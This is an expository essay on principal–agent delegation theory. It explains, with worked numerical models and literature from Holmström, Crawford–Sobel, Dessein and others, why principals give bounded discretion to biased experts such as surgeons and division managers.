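# Why principals give discretion to experts who do not share their preferences

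## What it means to give a biased expert discretion

Delegation means that one party, the principal, hands a task or decision to another, the agent, usually because the agent knows more about it. The agent often has different preferences from the principal. Principals regularly give wide freedom to experts who openly disagree with them, although tight control might seem the obvious choice. Since the late 1970s, economists and political scientists have studied when this makes sense.

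The common-sense view, known as the ally principle, is that a principal should, all else equal, give more discretion to agents who share her preferences. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, call it an axiom of institutional design but point to many cases in which practice departs from it. Johnson and Urpelainen (2014), in *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations*, found that international officials sometimes gain discretion even when they openly oppose what states want. Donor states, for instance, let officials from six organisations design UNAIDS, the joint United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, even though those organisations had condemned the plan. All else is rarely equal, and the expert who disagrees with the principal may also be the one with the relevant knowledge.

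### The parties and the grant

A patient who needs an operation is a principal, because she has the right to decide what happens to her body. The surgeon is her agent. Once he has opened her up, he can see how far the disease has spread, and she cannot. The extent of the disease determines which operation is best, and the formal literature calls such a fact the state. The surgeon's expertise is his ability to learn the state and interpret it correctly.

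Suppose a surgeon leans towards more extensive surgery than his patient would choose if she saw what he sees. The divergence between them is the gap between the operation he wants and the one she would want given the same findings. If they disagree only because he has read the scan and she has not, there is no divergence, and she loses nothing by leaving the choice to him.

Discretion is the set of choices the surgeon may make without going back to the patient for approval. He has almost none if she consents only to the removal of one named growth, full discretion if she consents to whatever he finds necessary, and something in between if she consents to anything short of removing the whole organ. Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, in *Delegation under anarchy*, define discretion slightly differently, as a grant of authority that fixes the goal and leaves the means open. In their example, a commander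 gives a lieutenant discretion by ordering him to take a hill, rather than ordering a frontal assault at noon. In the formal models, only the list of permitted actions restrains the agent, because he picks whichever of them he likes best, regardless of any stated goal.

Hawkins and colleagues argue that a principal must be able both to grant authority and to take it back. The United States Congress can remove a president by impeachment, but this does not make it his principal, because it did not give him the office. It becomes his principal when it gives him authority to write environmental regulations on its behalf and can later withdraw that authority.

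### Advice, autonomy and slack

The patient could ask the surgeon for advice but keep the decision herself. Economists call advice cheap talk when the message is free to send and the listener cannot check it. The surgeon knows that she will then do what she thinks best. If she suspects that he favours large operations, she will discount his recommendation of one, and he may slant his advice in response.

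Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, recall the economist Bengt Holmström's point that handing over a decision is equivalent to asking the agent for information while promising in advance how to act on it. Discretion therefore differs from advice in that the principal makes this commitment. A patient under anaesthesia is committed because she cannot overrule anybody while unconscious, but most principals are not bound in this way. The owner of a firm who lets a division manager choose investments can still reverse the choice the next morning, and a manager who expects this will start to slant his proposals as an adviser would. A principal can keep the commitment and still be able to withdraw authority for the future, as Hawkins and colleagues require of any principal, but she cannot overrule the decision that the agent has just made.

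Discretion differs from autonomy, though people often use the words interchangeably. The principal deliberately builds discretion into the arrangement. Autonomy, as Hawkins and colleagues use the term, is the room for independent action that the agent has once the principal's screening, monitoring and sanctions are in place, and some of that room exists only because control is imperfect. A surgeon whose patient consented only to one small excision, and whose notes nobody will ever read, has little discretion but a good deal of autonomy. The United Nations weapons inspectors in Iraq had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence, but little autonomy, because the United States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

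Agency slack is what the agent does with his freedom that the principal does not want. It can be shirking, when the agent puts in less effort than he should, or slippage, when he moves the outcome towards his own preferences. Slack differs from discretion and autonomy, which are the freedom itself and which an agent may use entirely for the principal's benefit.

Outsiders find slack hard to observe, so Heldt, Mello and colleagues (2022), in *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?*, inferred it from how principals reacted. Across sixteen United Nations institutions, they treated newly hired evaluators, new monitoring committees, budget cuts and staff cuts as signs of slack. Their example of shirking is the World Health Organization. A UN inspection unit reported in 1993 that it was falling short in improving local health systems, and member states froze its regular budget.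 Their example of slippage is the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization, whose judges the United States accused of making up rules. They concede that budgets fall for many reasons, and that a principal whose own preferences have changed may punish an agent who kept to the mandate. They note that one can also read the American campaign against the Appellate Body that way.

Slack also doesn't mean the principal was unwise to delegate. A patient who gives full consent to a surgeon inclined toward radical surgery can expect some slack and accept it in exchange for the surgeon's knowledge. Hawkins and colleagues use "agency losses" for the combined costs of contracting, monitoring and slack. Even a perfectly sincere agent causes some agency losses, because someone has to write the contract, so it makes sense to compare these losses with the value of the expertise.

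### Goals, effort and risk

So far the surgeon and the patient have differed over goals, that is, over which operation is best given the findings. They could agree completely on that and still differ over effort. For example, an extra biopsy might tell the surgeon which operation she needs, but he would rather go home. The 2012 manuscript of *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* makes the same distinction. Officials of existing organisations would rather help design a new one than be left out, but this does not make them willing to put in the effort to design it well, particularly if the new body may take over some of their own responsibilities.

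The distinction matters because solving one problem can worsen the other. A principal who worries about an agent's goals will want to limit the agent's choices. But Ball and Gao (2023), in *Benefiting from Bias*, point out that an agent with little control over a decision has little to gain from learning more about it. For example, a surgeon who is allowed to perform only one operation has no reason to order a biopsy to help choose between operations.

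A principal and an agent may also prefer different actions merely because they have different attitudes to risk, as Eisenhardt observed in a 1989 review quoted in TheorizeIt's *Agency theory*. A patient and her surgeon might rank every certain outcome identically, from full recovery to death, while the patient would accept a one-in-ten chance of dying for a cure and the surgeon would not. This kind of disagreement depends on the expert's uncertainty, and would disappear if the surgeon knew exactly what each operation would lead to.

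### A model with numbers

The standard model, which goes back to Holmström, deals only with goals. *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) states it compactly. The state θ is a number between 0 and 1, and every value is equally likely. The agent knows θ but the principal does not. Somebody must choose an action y, also a number. The principal wants y to equal θ, and her loss is (y − θ)². The agent wants y to equal θ + b, and his loss is (y − θ − b)². The positive number b measures how far their goals diverge. Both know b, and it is the same in every state.

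For the patient, 0 might stand for leaving everything in place and 1 for the most extensive operation she thinks any finding could justify. The surgeon always wants to go further than she does by b. Alonso and Matouschek interpret y as the size of an investment and b as a manager's taste for empire-building. Kováč and Krähmer (2013), in *Optimal Sequential Delegation*, list other pairs to which such models apply, including investors and financial advisers who earn commissions, and clients and their advocates. They also stress that in all these cases the principal cannot use payments to align the expert's choices with her own, so she can only decide what to let him do.

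Suppose first that she decides alone. For any action y that she fixes in advance, her average loss is

(y − 0.5)² + 1/12.

She picks 0.5, the expected state, because that makes the first term zero. The remaining 1/12, about 0.083, is the variance of the state, and no choice of y removes it because she does not know what the state is.

Now suppose she gives the agent complete freedom. He chooses θ + b and loses nothing. The action misses her ideal by b in every state, so she loses b². Full freedom is therefore better for her than deciding alone when b² is less than 1/12, which means b is below about 0.29.

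That is a large divergence on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. An agent with b = 0.2 overshoots by a fifth of the range every time, but she should still prefer him to her own best guess, because she avoids occasional large losses by accepting a small, constant one. If the disease is at 0.95, the fixed plan of 0.5 misses by 0.45, for a loss of 0.2025, while the surgeon's overshoot gives a loss of 0.04. If the disease is at 0.5, her plan is perfect and the surgeon's loss is again 0.04.

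| Divergence b | Average loss, full freedom | Average loss, deciding alone | Share of states in which deciding alone comes closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.083 | 20% |
| 0.20 | 0.040 | 0.083 | 40% |
| 0.28 | 0.078 | 0.083 | 56% |
| 0.30 | 0.090 | 0.083 | 60% |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.083 | 100% |

In the row for 0.28, full freedom is still the better policy, even though the principal would have done better with her own guess in more than half of all states. A principal who reviewed her agent's decisions one at a time, and counted how often her own guess would have been better, would wrongly conclude that she should never have delegated.

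This depends only partly on squaring the distance, which penalises large errors heavily and so makes the principal averse to risk. If she minds plain distance instead, her average loss is 0.25 when she decides alone and b when the agent is free to choose, so the cut-off moves from 0.29 to 0.25 and the rest of the argument stands. *Spatial Models of Delegation* (Bendor and Meirowitz, 2004) finds more generally that surprisingly few results in the delegation literature depend on risk aversion.

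The cut-off depends much more on how uncertain the principal is about the state. If the state could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, her loss from deciding alone would be four times as large, and she would tolerate a divergence of up to 0.58. The uncertainty principle, as Anesi and Seidmann call it, is the general claim that delegation is worth more when the state is more variable. They add that it obviously holds when the agent has full freedom but can fail when the principal restricts him.

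The expert's own knowledge matters in the same way. Kováč and Krähmer describe an expert whose signal equals the true state with probability p and is otherwise pure noise, and who cannot tell which he has received. If he is free to choose, the principal loses b² because his preferences differ from hers, plus (1 − p²)/12 because of what he still does not know. She should therefore prefer him to her own guess only if b is below 0.29 times p, so the limit for an expert whose signal is right half the time is half that for a fully informed one.

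### What the comparison leaves out

The principal can also give the agent partial freedom. A free agent with b = 0.2 will choose 1.2 when the state is 1, but the principal never wants an action above 1. She would lose nothing by forbidding such actions, which suggests that a ceiling on the agent's choice would improve on full freedom. Holmström posed the problem of how low to set the ceiling and how it should change as b grows.

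The comparison also assumes that the principal cannot ask the expert for the state and then choose for herself, correcting for his bias. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, showed that even when she can, she prefers to hand over control as long as the conflict between them is not too large relative to her uncertainty.

Another assumption is that the agent knows θ from the start, without any effort. Real experts have to run the tests and read the files, and discretion may be what makes them willing to do it. When learning θ takes effort, the agent with the smallest b may no longer be the principal's best choice.

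The hardest case is when the principal also delegates the job of checking the expert's work. A patient can limit what her surgeon does because she, or somebody acting for her, can find out afterwards which operation he performed. If the surgeon writes the only report on what he found and removed, she can't tell whether he kept to the limit, and she has no independent estimate of his bias, b, to help her decide how much to trust him next time.

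## How much discretion a biased expert should get

Holmström's equivalence result means that a principal who cannot pay her expert does no better by promising how she will act on his answers than by letting him choose from a list of permitted actions. The expert knows which action each answer leads to, so he gives whichever answer produces the action he likes best. A patient who promises to accept the large operation if her surgeon certifies advanced disease has in effect put that operation on the list. *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008) therefore reduces the design of a decision rule to the choice of such a list.

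This holds for rules that attach one definite action to each answer. A principal could instead attach a lottery to each answer, but Anesi and Seidmann report earlier proofs that she would not gain from this in the running model. Deciding how much discretion to give therefore means deciding which actions to put on the list.

### Where to put the ceiling

Suppose the principal allows every action up to a ceiling c. The agent wants θ + b. In states below c − b he gets what he wants, and she loses b². In states above c − b he hits the ceiling and chooses c, and she loses (c − θ)². Averaging over all states gives a loss of

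b²(c − b) + [(1 − c)³ + b³]/3.

If the principal raises the ceiling c slightly, her loss changes at the rate b² − (1 − c)². This rate is zero at the best ceiling, c = 1 − b, where her loss is b² − 4b³/3. The formula applies up to b = 0.5, beyond which she does best to fix the action at 0.5.

A ceiling of 1 − b is right because it equals the action the principal would choose if she knew only that the agent had hit the ceiling. He hits it in every state from 1 − 2b to 1, and the average of those states is 1 − b. *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent* (Semenov, 2012) gives the corresponding condition for states that are not equally likely, in a mirror-image model where the agent prefers lower actions than the principal does and she sets a floor.

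| Divergence b | Best ceiling | Share of states in which the agent gets his way | Average loss with the ceiling | Average loss, full freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 80% | 0.009 | 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 60% | 0.029 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 40% | 0.054 | 0.090 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 20% | 0.075 | 0.160 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0% | 0.083 | 0.250 |

The principal's loss from deciding alone is 0.083 in every row. Giving the agent full freedom is better than deciding alone only while their preferences diverge by less than about 0.29. At that divergence, the right ceiling on the agent's choices keeps the loss to 0.051. Some discretion is better than none until the divergence reaches 0.5.

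The ceiling also never leaves the patient worse off than full freedom would, whatever the state. For example, the surgeon with b = 0.2 may now go no further than 0.8. If the disease is at 0.8, he does exactly what the patient wants. If it is at 1, he falls short by 0.2, and she loses 0.04, the same amount she would have lost from his overshoot.

Setting the ceiling slightly wrong does little harm, and setting it too high is safer than setting it too low. A ceiling that is too low by x adds bx² + x³/3 to her loss, while one too high by x adds only bx² − x³/3. For b = 0.2, a ceiling of 0.4 raises her loss from 0.029 to 0.083, which eliminates almost all the benefit of consulting the surgeon. Removing the ceiling raises her loss only to 0.040.

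### The ally principle and the uncertainty principle

As b grows, the best ceiling falls. The agent never wants less than b, so he uses only actions from b to 1 − b, and this range shrinks from both ends as b grows, which is the ally principle for discretion. The principal's loss also rises with b up to b = 0.5, so if she could choose between two equally well-informed agents, she would take the one closer to her. Her preference for closer agents still holds under some changes to the model that make the ally principle for discretion fail, although people often treat the two claims as one.

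Both claims assume that the principal knows the agent's bias b, that this bias is the same in every state, that she will not overrule him afterwards, and that he acquires his expertise without effort.

To illustrate the uncertainty principle, suppose the state is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and L. The best ceiling is then L − b, and the principal's loss is b² − 4b³/(3L), compared with L²/12 if she decides alone. If b is 0.3 and L doubles from 1 to 2, the agent gets his way in 70% of states instead of 40%. The principal's loss with the ceiling rises from 0.054 to 0.072, while her loss from deciding alone rises from 0.083 to 0.333. Discretion therefore reduces her loss by 0.261 when L is 2, compared with 0.029 when L is 1.

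The same arithmetic applies when experts differ in how much they know. If an expert's signal is right only with probability p, as in Kováč and Krähmer's model, he discounts it, so his best estimate of the state varies over a range of width p instead of 1. Discretion helps the principal only if b is below p/2. With b = 0.2, a fully informed surgeon uses a range from 0.2 to 0.8, while one whose signal is right half the time should get only 0.45 to 0.55. A more accurate expert therefore gets a wider range, provided the principal knows how accurate he is.

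### Why the permitted range has no holes

So far the principal has only considered ceilings. Forbidding actions in the middle would not help her in this model, because the best list is every action from b to 1 − b, as Melumad and Shibano proved in 1991, according to Anesi and Seidmann.

*Optimal Delegation under Unknown Bias* (Tanner, 2018) explains why in terms of risk. Suppose the principal forbids an interval of actions of width w. An agent who would have chosen an action in the lower half of the interval now chooses its bottom edge, and one who would have chosen an action in the upper half chooses its top edge. His average overshoot is still b, but it now varies between b − w/2 and b + w/2. A principal who minds large errors more than small ones dislikes this variation. With squared losses, forbidding the interval raises her expected loss by w³/12. This increase does not depend on b,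 so forbidding the interval is no more useful against a very biased agent than against a mildly biased one.

The result requires the agent to respond to the state as strongly as the principal does. Alonso and Matouschek give general conditions under which an unbroken range is best, and show that these conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the principal's. If a surgeon dislikes both very small and very large operations and tends towards a medium one whatever he finds, a patient may do well to forbid the medium operation, because this forces the surgeon to act on what he has seen. An unbroken range may also not be best if the likelihood of different states changes too steeply from one state to the next, relative to the divergence in preferences.

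### When only a few states are possible

In the running model, the state can take any value between 0 and 1. Anesi and Seidmann let the state take only a few evenly spaced values and keep everything else the same, and this changes the answer.

Suppose the surgeon can find only three things, at 0, 0.5 and 1, all equally likely, and that b is 0.2. The patient permits only the operations 0, 0.5 and 1. The surgeon would like 0.2, 0.7 or 1.2, depending on what he finds, but the nearest permitted operation is always the one the patient wants, so she loses nothing. Forbidding everything in between helps her here, although in the original model gaps in the permitted range only hurt her. This works whenever b is no more than half the distance between neighbouring states.

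The same list fails at b = 0.3. When the surgeon finds nothing, he wants 0.3, which is closer to 0.5 than to 0. The lists below are best for the patient if the surgeon takes the smaller operation whenever two are equally close to his ideal.

| Divergence b | Permitted actions | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0, 0.50, 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.03, 0.57, 1.03 | 0.002 |
| 0.4 | 0.10, 0.70, 1.10 | 0.020 |

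As the divergence b rises from 0.3 to 0.4, every permitted action rises and none is removed. The distance from the lowest to the highest stays the same, and the agent's choices vary slightly more. The patient drops the top option only once b passes 0.5. The ally principle for discretion therefore fails over most of the range, although large increases in divergence eventually shorten the list of permitted actions. Throughout the range, she still prefers an agent whose preferences are close to hers, as Anesi and Seidmann prove for any finite number of states.

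The top option, 1.10, is larger than anything the patient would ever want. She allows it so that the surgeon will choose 0.70 when the disease is at 0.5. He then wants 0.9 and would choose 1 if he could, but 1.10 is excessive enough to make him stay at 0.70. Anesi and Seidmann suggest that academic tenure may work similarly, with a university making its deans offer unduly generous terms to good candidates so that the deans will let the weak ones go.

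They also see compromises being excluded in criminal trials. Jurors eager to reach a verdict may settle on manslaughter when the evidence for murder is unclear. The judge tells them to convict on the lesser charge only if they agree that the defendant committed it, which rules out manslaughter as a compromise.

The uncertainty principle can fail too. Anesi and Seidmann give an example with three states, not all equally likely, in which more risk makes delegation less valuable. This can happen when the extra risk creates states that are hard to separate with a list of permitted actions. Suppose b is 0.5 and there are two equally likely states, 0.2 and 1.2. If the principal permits only those two actions, she always gets her ideal outcome and avoids the expected loss of 0.25 from deciding alone. Now split the lower state into 0 and 0.4, each half as likely as 0.2 was. The average state is unchanged,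 and the expected loss from deciding alone rises to 0.27. But the agent is too tempted to overshoot for any list to separate the three states cleanly. The best list is 0.3, 0.7 and 1.2, which leaves an expected loss of 0.045, so delegation now reduces her loss by only 0.225.

### Experts who know less

Anesi and Seidmann show that a principal choosing between two agents with the same bias can do better with the less knowledgeable one. This holds for intermediate divergences between the principal's and the agents' preferences whenever there are at least four possible states, and it also holds in Holmström's original model.

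In the running model, a patient can do better with a less informed surgeon. The surgeon with b = 0.2 leaves her with a loss of 0.029 under the best ceiling. Suppose a colleague has the same bias but can tell only whether the disease is in the lower or the upper half of the scale, and the patient permits him two operations, 0.25 and 0.75. In the lower half he wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.25, and in the upper half he wants 0.95, which is closer to 0.75. He therefore always picks the operation she would pick if she knew what he knows. Her loss comes only from their shared uncertainty about where the disease lies within each half, and it is 1/48, or about 0.021.

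The colleague's ignorance helps because the choices he would want are far apart. The better surgeon can shade his choice upwards by small steps, and the patient cannot stop him without losing the surgeon's information. The colleague could exaggerate only by a large step, which he does not want to do. This depends on the patient knowing exactly which distinctions the colleague can make, and on the colleague not learning more once he has the job. Anesi and Seidmann also find cases in which the agent would rather know less. Their example is a defence lawyer who has to report intended perjury to the court, so she avoids asking her client very detailed questions.

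By contrast, Kováč and Krähmer's noisier expert deserves less discretion and is worth less to the principal. That expert knows less about every state, whereas the colleague reliably knows one coarse fact. A principal therefore needs to know in what way an expert is less informed before deciding how much discretion to give.

Semenov studies an agent who sometimes knows the state and sometimes knows nothing, and the principal can't tell which. In the running model, an uninformed agent wants 0.5 + b, while the principal wants 0.5. Since he has no information to contribute in that case, she would like to make him choose a lower action without restricting him when he is informed. She can do this by forbidding a range of actions around 0.5 + b.

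If b is 0.1, an ignorant agent wants 0.6. If the principal forbids everything between 0.55 and 0.65, he moves down to 0.55, which reduces her loss by 0.0075. When he is informed, the gap raises her loss by less than 0.0001 on average, so she benefits from it even if there is only a 2% chance that he knows nothing. Semenov compares such lists of permitted decisions with a judge's powers in a criminal case, where the judge may acquit or choose a sentence from a range set by law, but may not choose anything between acquittal and the minimum sentence.

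Contrary to the ally principle, greater bias can raise the most extreme action that some moderately biased agents are allowed to take. Suppose the agent is equally likely to be informed or ignorant. If his bias b is 0.2, the principal should allow every action up to about 0.54 and also the single action 0.86, which is above the ceiling of 0.80 she would set for an agent who always knows the state. If b rises to 0.24, the isolated option moves up to 0.92, because a more biased agent wants a larger action when he is ignorant and she has to move the option further away to stop him from taking it. At b = 0.25 she withdraws the option, leaving only a ceiling of about 0.56.

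### When the principal does not know the bias

Until now the principal has known b exactly. Suppose instead that the agent's bias is 0.1 or 0.3, with equal probability, and only he knows which. She would like to set a ceiling of 0.9 if his bias is 0.1 and 0.7 if it is 0.3. But if she asks him, he will say 0.1 in both cases, because his upward bias makes him prefer the higher ceiling.

Tanner's main result is that the principal should set one ceiling for all agents rather than try to sort them, however many types there are and however likely each is. This holds for squared losses and for any that weight large errors even more heavily. In the running model, as long as the ceiling lies above every agent's lowest preferred choice, it equals 1 minus the square root of the average of b². For equally likely biases of 0.1 and 0.3, this gives 0.776, slightly stricter than the 0.80 she would set for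 an agent with the average bias, because the damage an agent does grows with the square of his bias.

Not knowing each agent's bias raises the principal's average loss only slightly, from 0.031 to 0.033 under the common ceiling. The increase is larger, from 0.042 to 0.054, if half of the agents share her goals completely and the other half have a bias of 0.5, but she still does much better than if she decided alone. Tanner also shows that the common range should be smaller when the agents' biases are generally larger. The ally principle therefore holds for a pool of candidates whom the principal cannot tell apart.

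If all the possible biases are below 0.5, sorting agents by bias becomes worthwhile when the principal minds large errors less, so that her loss grows more slowly than the square of the error. She then has to make the less biased agent's list of options unattractive to the more biased agent, which she can do by removing some options from the middle of it.

In one of Tanner's examples, the losses are plain distances and the agent's bias is either 0.1 or 0.4. The agent may choose between two lists of actions. One contains 0.1 to 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.7, and the other contains 0.4 to 0.69. The more biased agent has no use for actions below 0.4 and would often want one in the gap between 0.4 and 0.6, so he prefers the second list even though it stops slightly lower. The less biased agent accepts the gap because he values the low actions. Oddly, this means the less biased agent chooses the list with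 the more extreme options. Compared with a common ceiling of 0.7, offering the two lists reduces the principal's loss by only about 0.001 if the agent is the more biased one, and not at all otherwise.

Kováč and Krähmer find the same kind of menu when the expert privately knows his ability rather than his bias. The principal offers the better expert extreme options without a middle and the weaker one a range of moderate options. The extreme list is unattractive to the weaker expert because he expects to end up unsure, and so will probably want something moderate. If the experts' abilities don't differ enough relative to their bias, one list for everybody is better.

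Regulators sometimes offer menus. Tanner cites the American regional telephone companies, which could choose between price caps and various plans for sharing their earnings. Tanner expects such choices to be more common where a principal can spread her risks over many decisions, because she then has less reason to fear variation in any single one.

### When the principal has no idea which states are likely

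A company entering an unfamiliar market may know roughly what could happen there but not how likely each outcome is. The formula for the ceiling is then hard to justify, because it comes from an average over states weighted by those probabilities. *Delegation without Priors* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the principal knows the range of possible states and the agent's bias, but not the probability of any state. She judges each rule by the largest loss it could cause in any state.

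If she has to commit to a single list, her choice is almost all-or-nothing. If the agent's decision depends on the state at all, then in some state he gets his own ideal action, or one even worse for her, and she loses at least b². If she fixes the action at 0.5, her worst loss is 0.25. She should therefore let him choose freely between 0 and 1 when b is at most 0.5, and give him no discretion when it is larger. She no longer needs the gradual tightening that the ally principle recommends.

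Under Holmström's ceiling of 1 − b, the principal's loss is at most b² in every state, the same guarantee she would get by letting the agent go up to 1. A principal who is unsure how likely each state is can therefore keep this ceiling without weakening her protection against the worst case. Any lower ceiling would weaken that protection.

Lotteries do help her here. Suppose b is 0.5. With probability one third she fixes the action at 0.25, and with probability two thirds she lets the agent choose anything between 0.5 and 1. The fixed action limits her loss when the state is low, and the range limits it when the state is high. Her expected loss is at most 0.1875 in any state, whereas with the best single list it can reach 0.25.

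The best rule of this kind always offers a low default action. It excludes actions just above the default, but may allow a range of higher actions whose lower and upper limits the principal draws at random. The gap stops the agent from choosing a slightly higher action when the state is low. The randomness discourages exaggeration because aiming for a higher action also makes the result less predictable, which the agent dislikes. This is comparable, according to He and colleagues, to a fine in a setting where nobody can charge one.

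They see something similar in how companies approve large investments. A division can carry on as before or propose a project. If the project fails, the division stays where it was. If it succeeds, the manager gets a much larger budget and some freedom in how to spend it. The same rule remains optimal if headquarters knows only an upper limit on the manager's bias and treats him as though he were at that limit, even if his bias varies with market conditions in unknown ways.

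How much the lottery improves the guarantee depends heavily on b. At b = 0.5, the best rule lowers the worst expected loss from 0.25 to about 0.17. At b = 0.2, the reduction is only from 0.040 to 0.039, which hardly seems worth the trouble of committing to a lottery. Protecting against the worst case can also raise the principal's average loss. If b is 0.4 and all states are equally likely, she loses 0.116 on average under the best worst-case rule, compared with 0.083 if she ignores the expert completely and 0.075 under an ordinary ceiling.

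## Why giving up the decision can beat asking for advice

Keeping the decision seems better for the patient than giving the surgeon discretion. She could ask him which operation he recommends and subtract his known bias, b, to get the benefit of his knowledge without his preferences. If b is 0.1 and he recommends 0.6, she would choose 0.5.

But the surgeon can predict that she will subtract 0.1. If the disease is at 0.5, he wants 0.6, so he recommends 0.7. If she learns to subtract 0.2, he recommends 0.8. Whatever rule she uses to turn his number into an operation, he will name the number that gets him the operation he wants, so she can't trust any precise number he gives.

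### What a biased adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much information survives this. They looked for equilibria, in which the expert would not gain by talking differently and the listener would not gain by responding differently. In every equilibrium, the expert in effect reveals only which of a few intervals the state lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in a *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and repaired it. The theorem stands.)

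With b = 0.1, the surgeon can convey only whether the disease is below or above 0.3. The patient then chooses the midpoint of the reported range, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". If the disease is at exactly 0.3, the surgeon wants 0.4, which is halfway between the two operations, so he doesn't mind which one she picks. Below 0.3 he prefers 0.15, and above it he prefers 0.65. He has no reason to lie, because calling a low case "high" would take her further than he wants.

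The upper category is wider because the surgeon's bias makes "high" a less credible message than "low". In general, each category is 4b wider than the one below it. At b = 0.2, the lower category covers only states below 0.1. At b = 0.25, it disappears, and the surgeon's advice conveys no information.

The largest possible number of categories, N, is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1. The patient's average loss is then

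1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose if the N categories were equally wide. The second is the extra loss that arises because the bias makes their widths unequal.

| Divergence b | Categories | Average loss, advice | Average loss, full freedom |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.031 | 0.010 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.061 | 0.040 |
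| 0.28 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.078 |
| 0.30 | 1 | 0.083 | 0.090 |

The table shows advice at its best, because it assumes that the surgeon and patient coordinate on the most informative equilibrium. Both prefer that equilibrium before the surgeon learns the state, but there is always another in which the surgeon talks at random and the patient ignores him, and there may be several in between.

Blume, Lai and Lim (2017), in a survey also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, report that economists have used this model to explain, among other things, why credit ratings come in so few grades, the information content of stock reports, and the Federal Reserve's policy announcements.

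### Why losing control costs less

Dessein's case for delegation rests on a comparison between two kinds of loss, and the running model shows each step of it.

First, the surgeon gains nothing on average by being a biased adviser. The patient knows his bias and allows for it, so with b = 0.1 the average operation she chooses is 0.5, the same as if he were unbiased. His incentive to exaggerate only reduces the information she receives, which hurts him too. His average loss is 0.041. If he could bind himself to report the exact state, she would choose her ideal operation every time, and his loss would fall to 0.010 and hers to zero. Both would prefer this, but she has no reason to believe him if he merely promises to report truthfully.

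Second, the surgeon uses all his information when he decides, because he performs a different operation for each finding. The patient's only loss is the b² from his overshoot, however uncertain she is about the state.

Third, the patient's loss under full freedom, b², is smaller than the loss from any informative advice. The second term of the formula for advice is b² multiplied by (N² − 1)/3. That multiplier is 1 with two categories and larger with more, so the second term alone is at least b², and the first term adds to the loss.

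When the divergence is between 0.25 and the cut-off of about 0.29, advice conveys nothing, but full freedom still beats the patient's own guess. At every divergence below 0.5, a patient who can set the best ceiling does better than one who asks for advice.

Oddly, the loss from asking for advice is largest relative to the loss from handing over control when the expert almost agrees with the principal. When his bias b is small, she loses about b/3 by asking for advice and b² by handing over control, and b² shrinks much faster as b falls. At b = 0.01, she loses 33 times as much by asking for advice. *Leveraging private information when interests diverge* (Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof, 2026) summarises Dessein's intuition in the same way: the bias in what the expert communicates is an order of magnitude larger than the bias in what he would decide.

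### Where the comparison changes

If the state could lie anywhere between 0 and 2, the limits on b for informative advice and for full freedom would both double, the first to 0.5. Dessein's argument also depends on having a single expert who knows the state, a principal with no information of her own, and a bias whose size and direction they both know.

For delegation to beat advice, the decision must also have many possible answers. Suppose the patient can have only a small operation, 0.25, or a large one, 0.75. She wants the large one if the disease is above 0.5, and the surgeon wants it if the disease is above 0.5 − b. If he recommends the one he prefers, she should follow his recommendation for any b below 0.5. If b = 0.2, she can infer from a recommendation of "large" that the disease is between 0.3 and 1. The midpoint, 0.65, is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. She gets the same operation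 whether he decides or advises, so she gains nothing by giving up control.

The argument can fail altogether if the expert's bias depends on what he knows. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof built a small game with such a bias. A manager has to choose project A, B or C, and only the worker knows which of four states they are in. Both want A in the first state, B in the second and C in the third, and these three states are equally likely. In the fourth state their preferences are opposed, with the manager earning 120 points from A, 80 from B and 10 from C, and the worker earning 10, 80 and 120.

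Suppose there is a 60% chance that the state is one of the three where the manager and the expert agree. If the manager delegates, she does best by forbidding C, which earns her 70 points on average. If she keeps the decision and listens to the expert, she can earn about 75.

She does this by being unpredictable. In the fourth state, the worker would like to pretend that it is the third, so that she chooses C. She responds to that claim by choosing C with probability 7/11 and A with probability 4/11. This gamble is worth 80 points to him, the same as claiming that it is the second state, which leads her to choose B for certain. So he sometimes settles for B, the compromise. A worker who makes the decision himself never settles for B in that state when C is available, because he knows the state and takes his favourite project from the permitted list. But listening gives the manager an advantage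 only if she and the worker coordinate on this rather intricate equilibrium. In the simpler equilibrium, listening also earns her 70.

### If the principal can overrule

This assumes that the principal does not overrule the expert. With b = 0.1, the patient can infer from a proposal of 0.6 that the disease is at 0.5, and if she is still awake she can ask for 0.5 instead. A surgeon who expects this is only an adviser again, and the patient's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.031.

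In *Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), Baker, Gibbons and Murphy claim that a boss at work can always overturn a subordinate's decision, so formal authority stays at the top whatever the organisation chart looks like. She can delegate only informally, by promising not to overturn decisions and keeping that promise because breaking it would do her too much harm later.

The running model gives a rough idea of when such a promise will hold. Suppose a firm's owner lets a division manager make a series of investment decisions, with b = 0.1. She gains 0.010 by overruling him once. If he then treats every later proposal as mere advice, she loses an extra 0.021 on each later decision. She does better to keep her word as long as each decision matters to her at least 0.32 times as much as the one before it. This threshold rises to 0.66 at b = 0.2 and 0.94 at b = 0.28, because she gains more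 by overruling him and loses less afterwards. Informal delegation therefore breaks down first with the experts whose preferences differ most from hers, even where giving them full freedom would still be better for her if she could commit to it.

Dessein finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off unless the conflict is extreme. The expert shapes his proposals to get them past her, so they reflect the state less closely. A ceiling doesn't have this drawback, because she sets it before he learns anything and does not react to his proposals.

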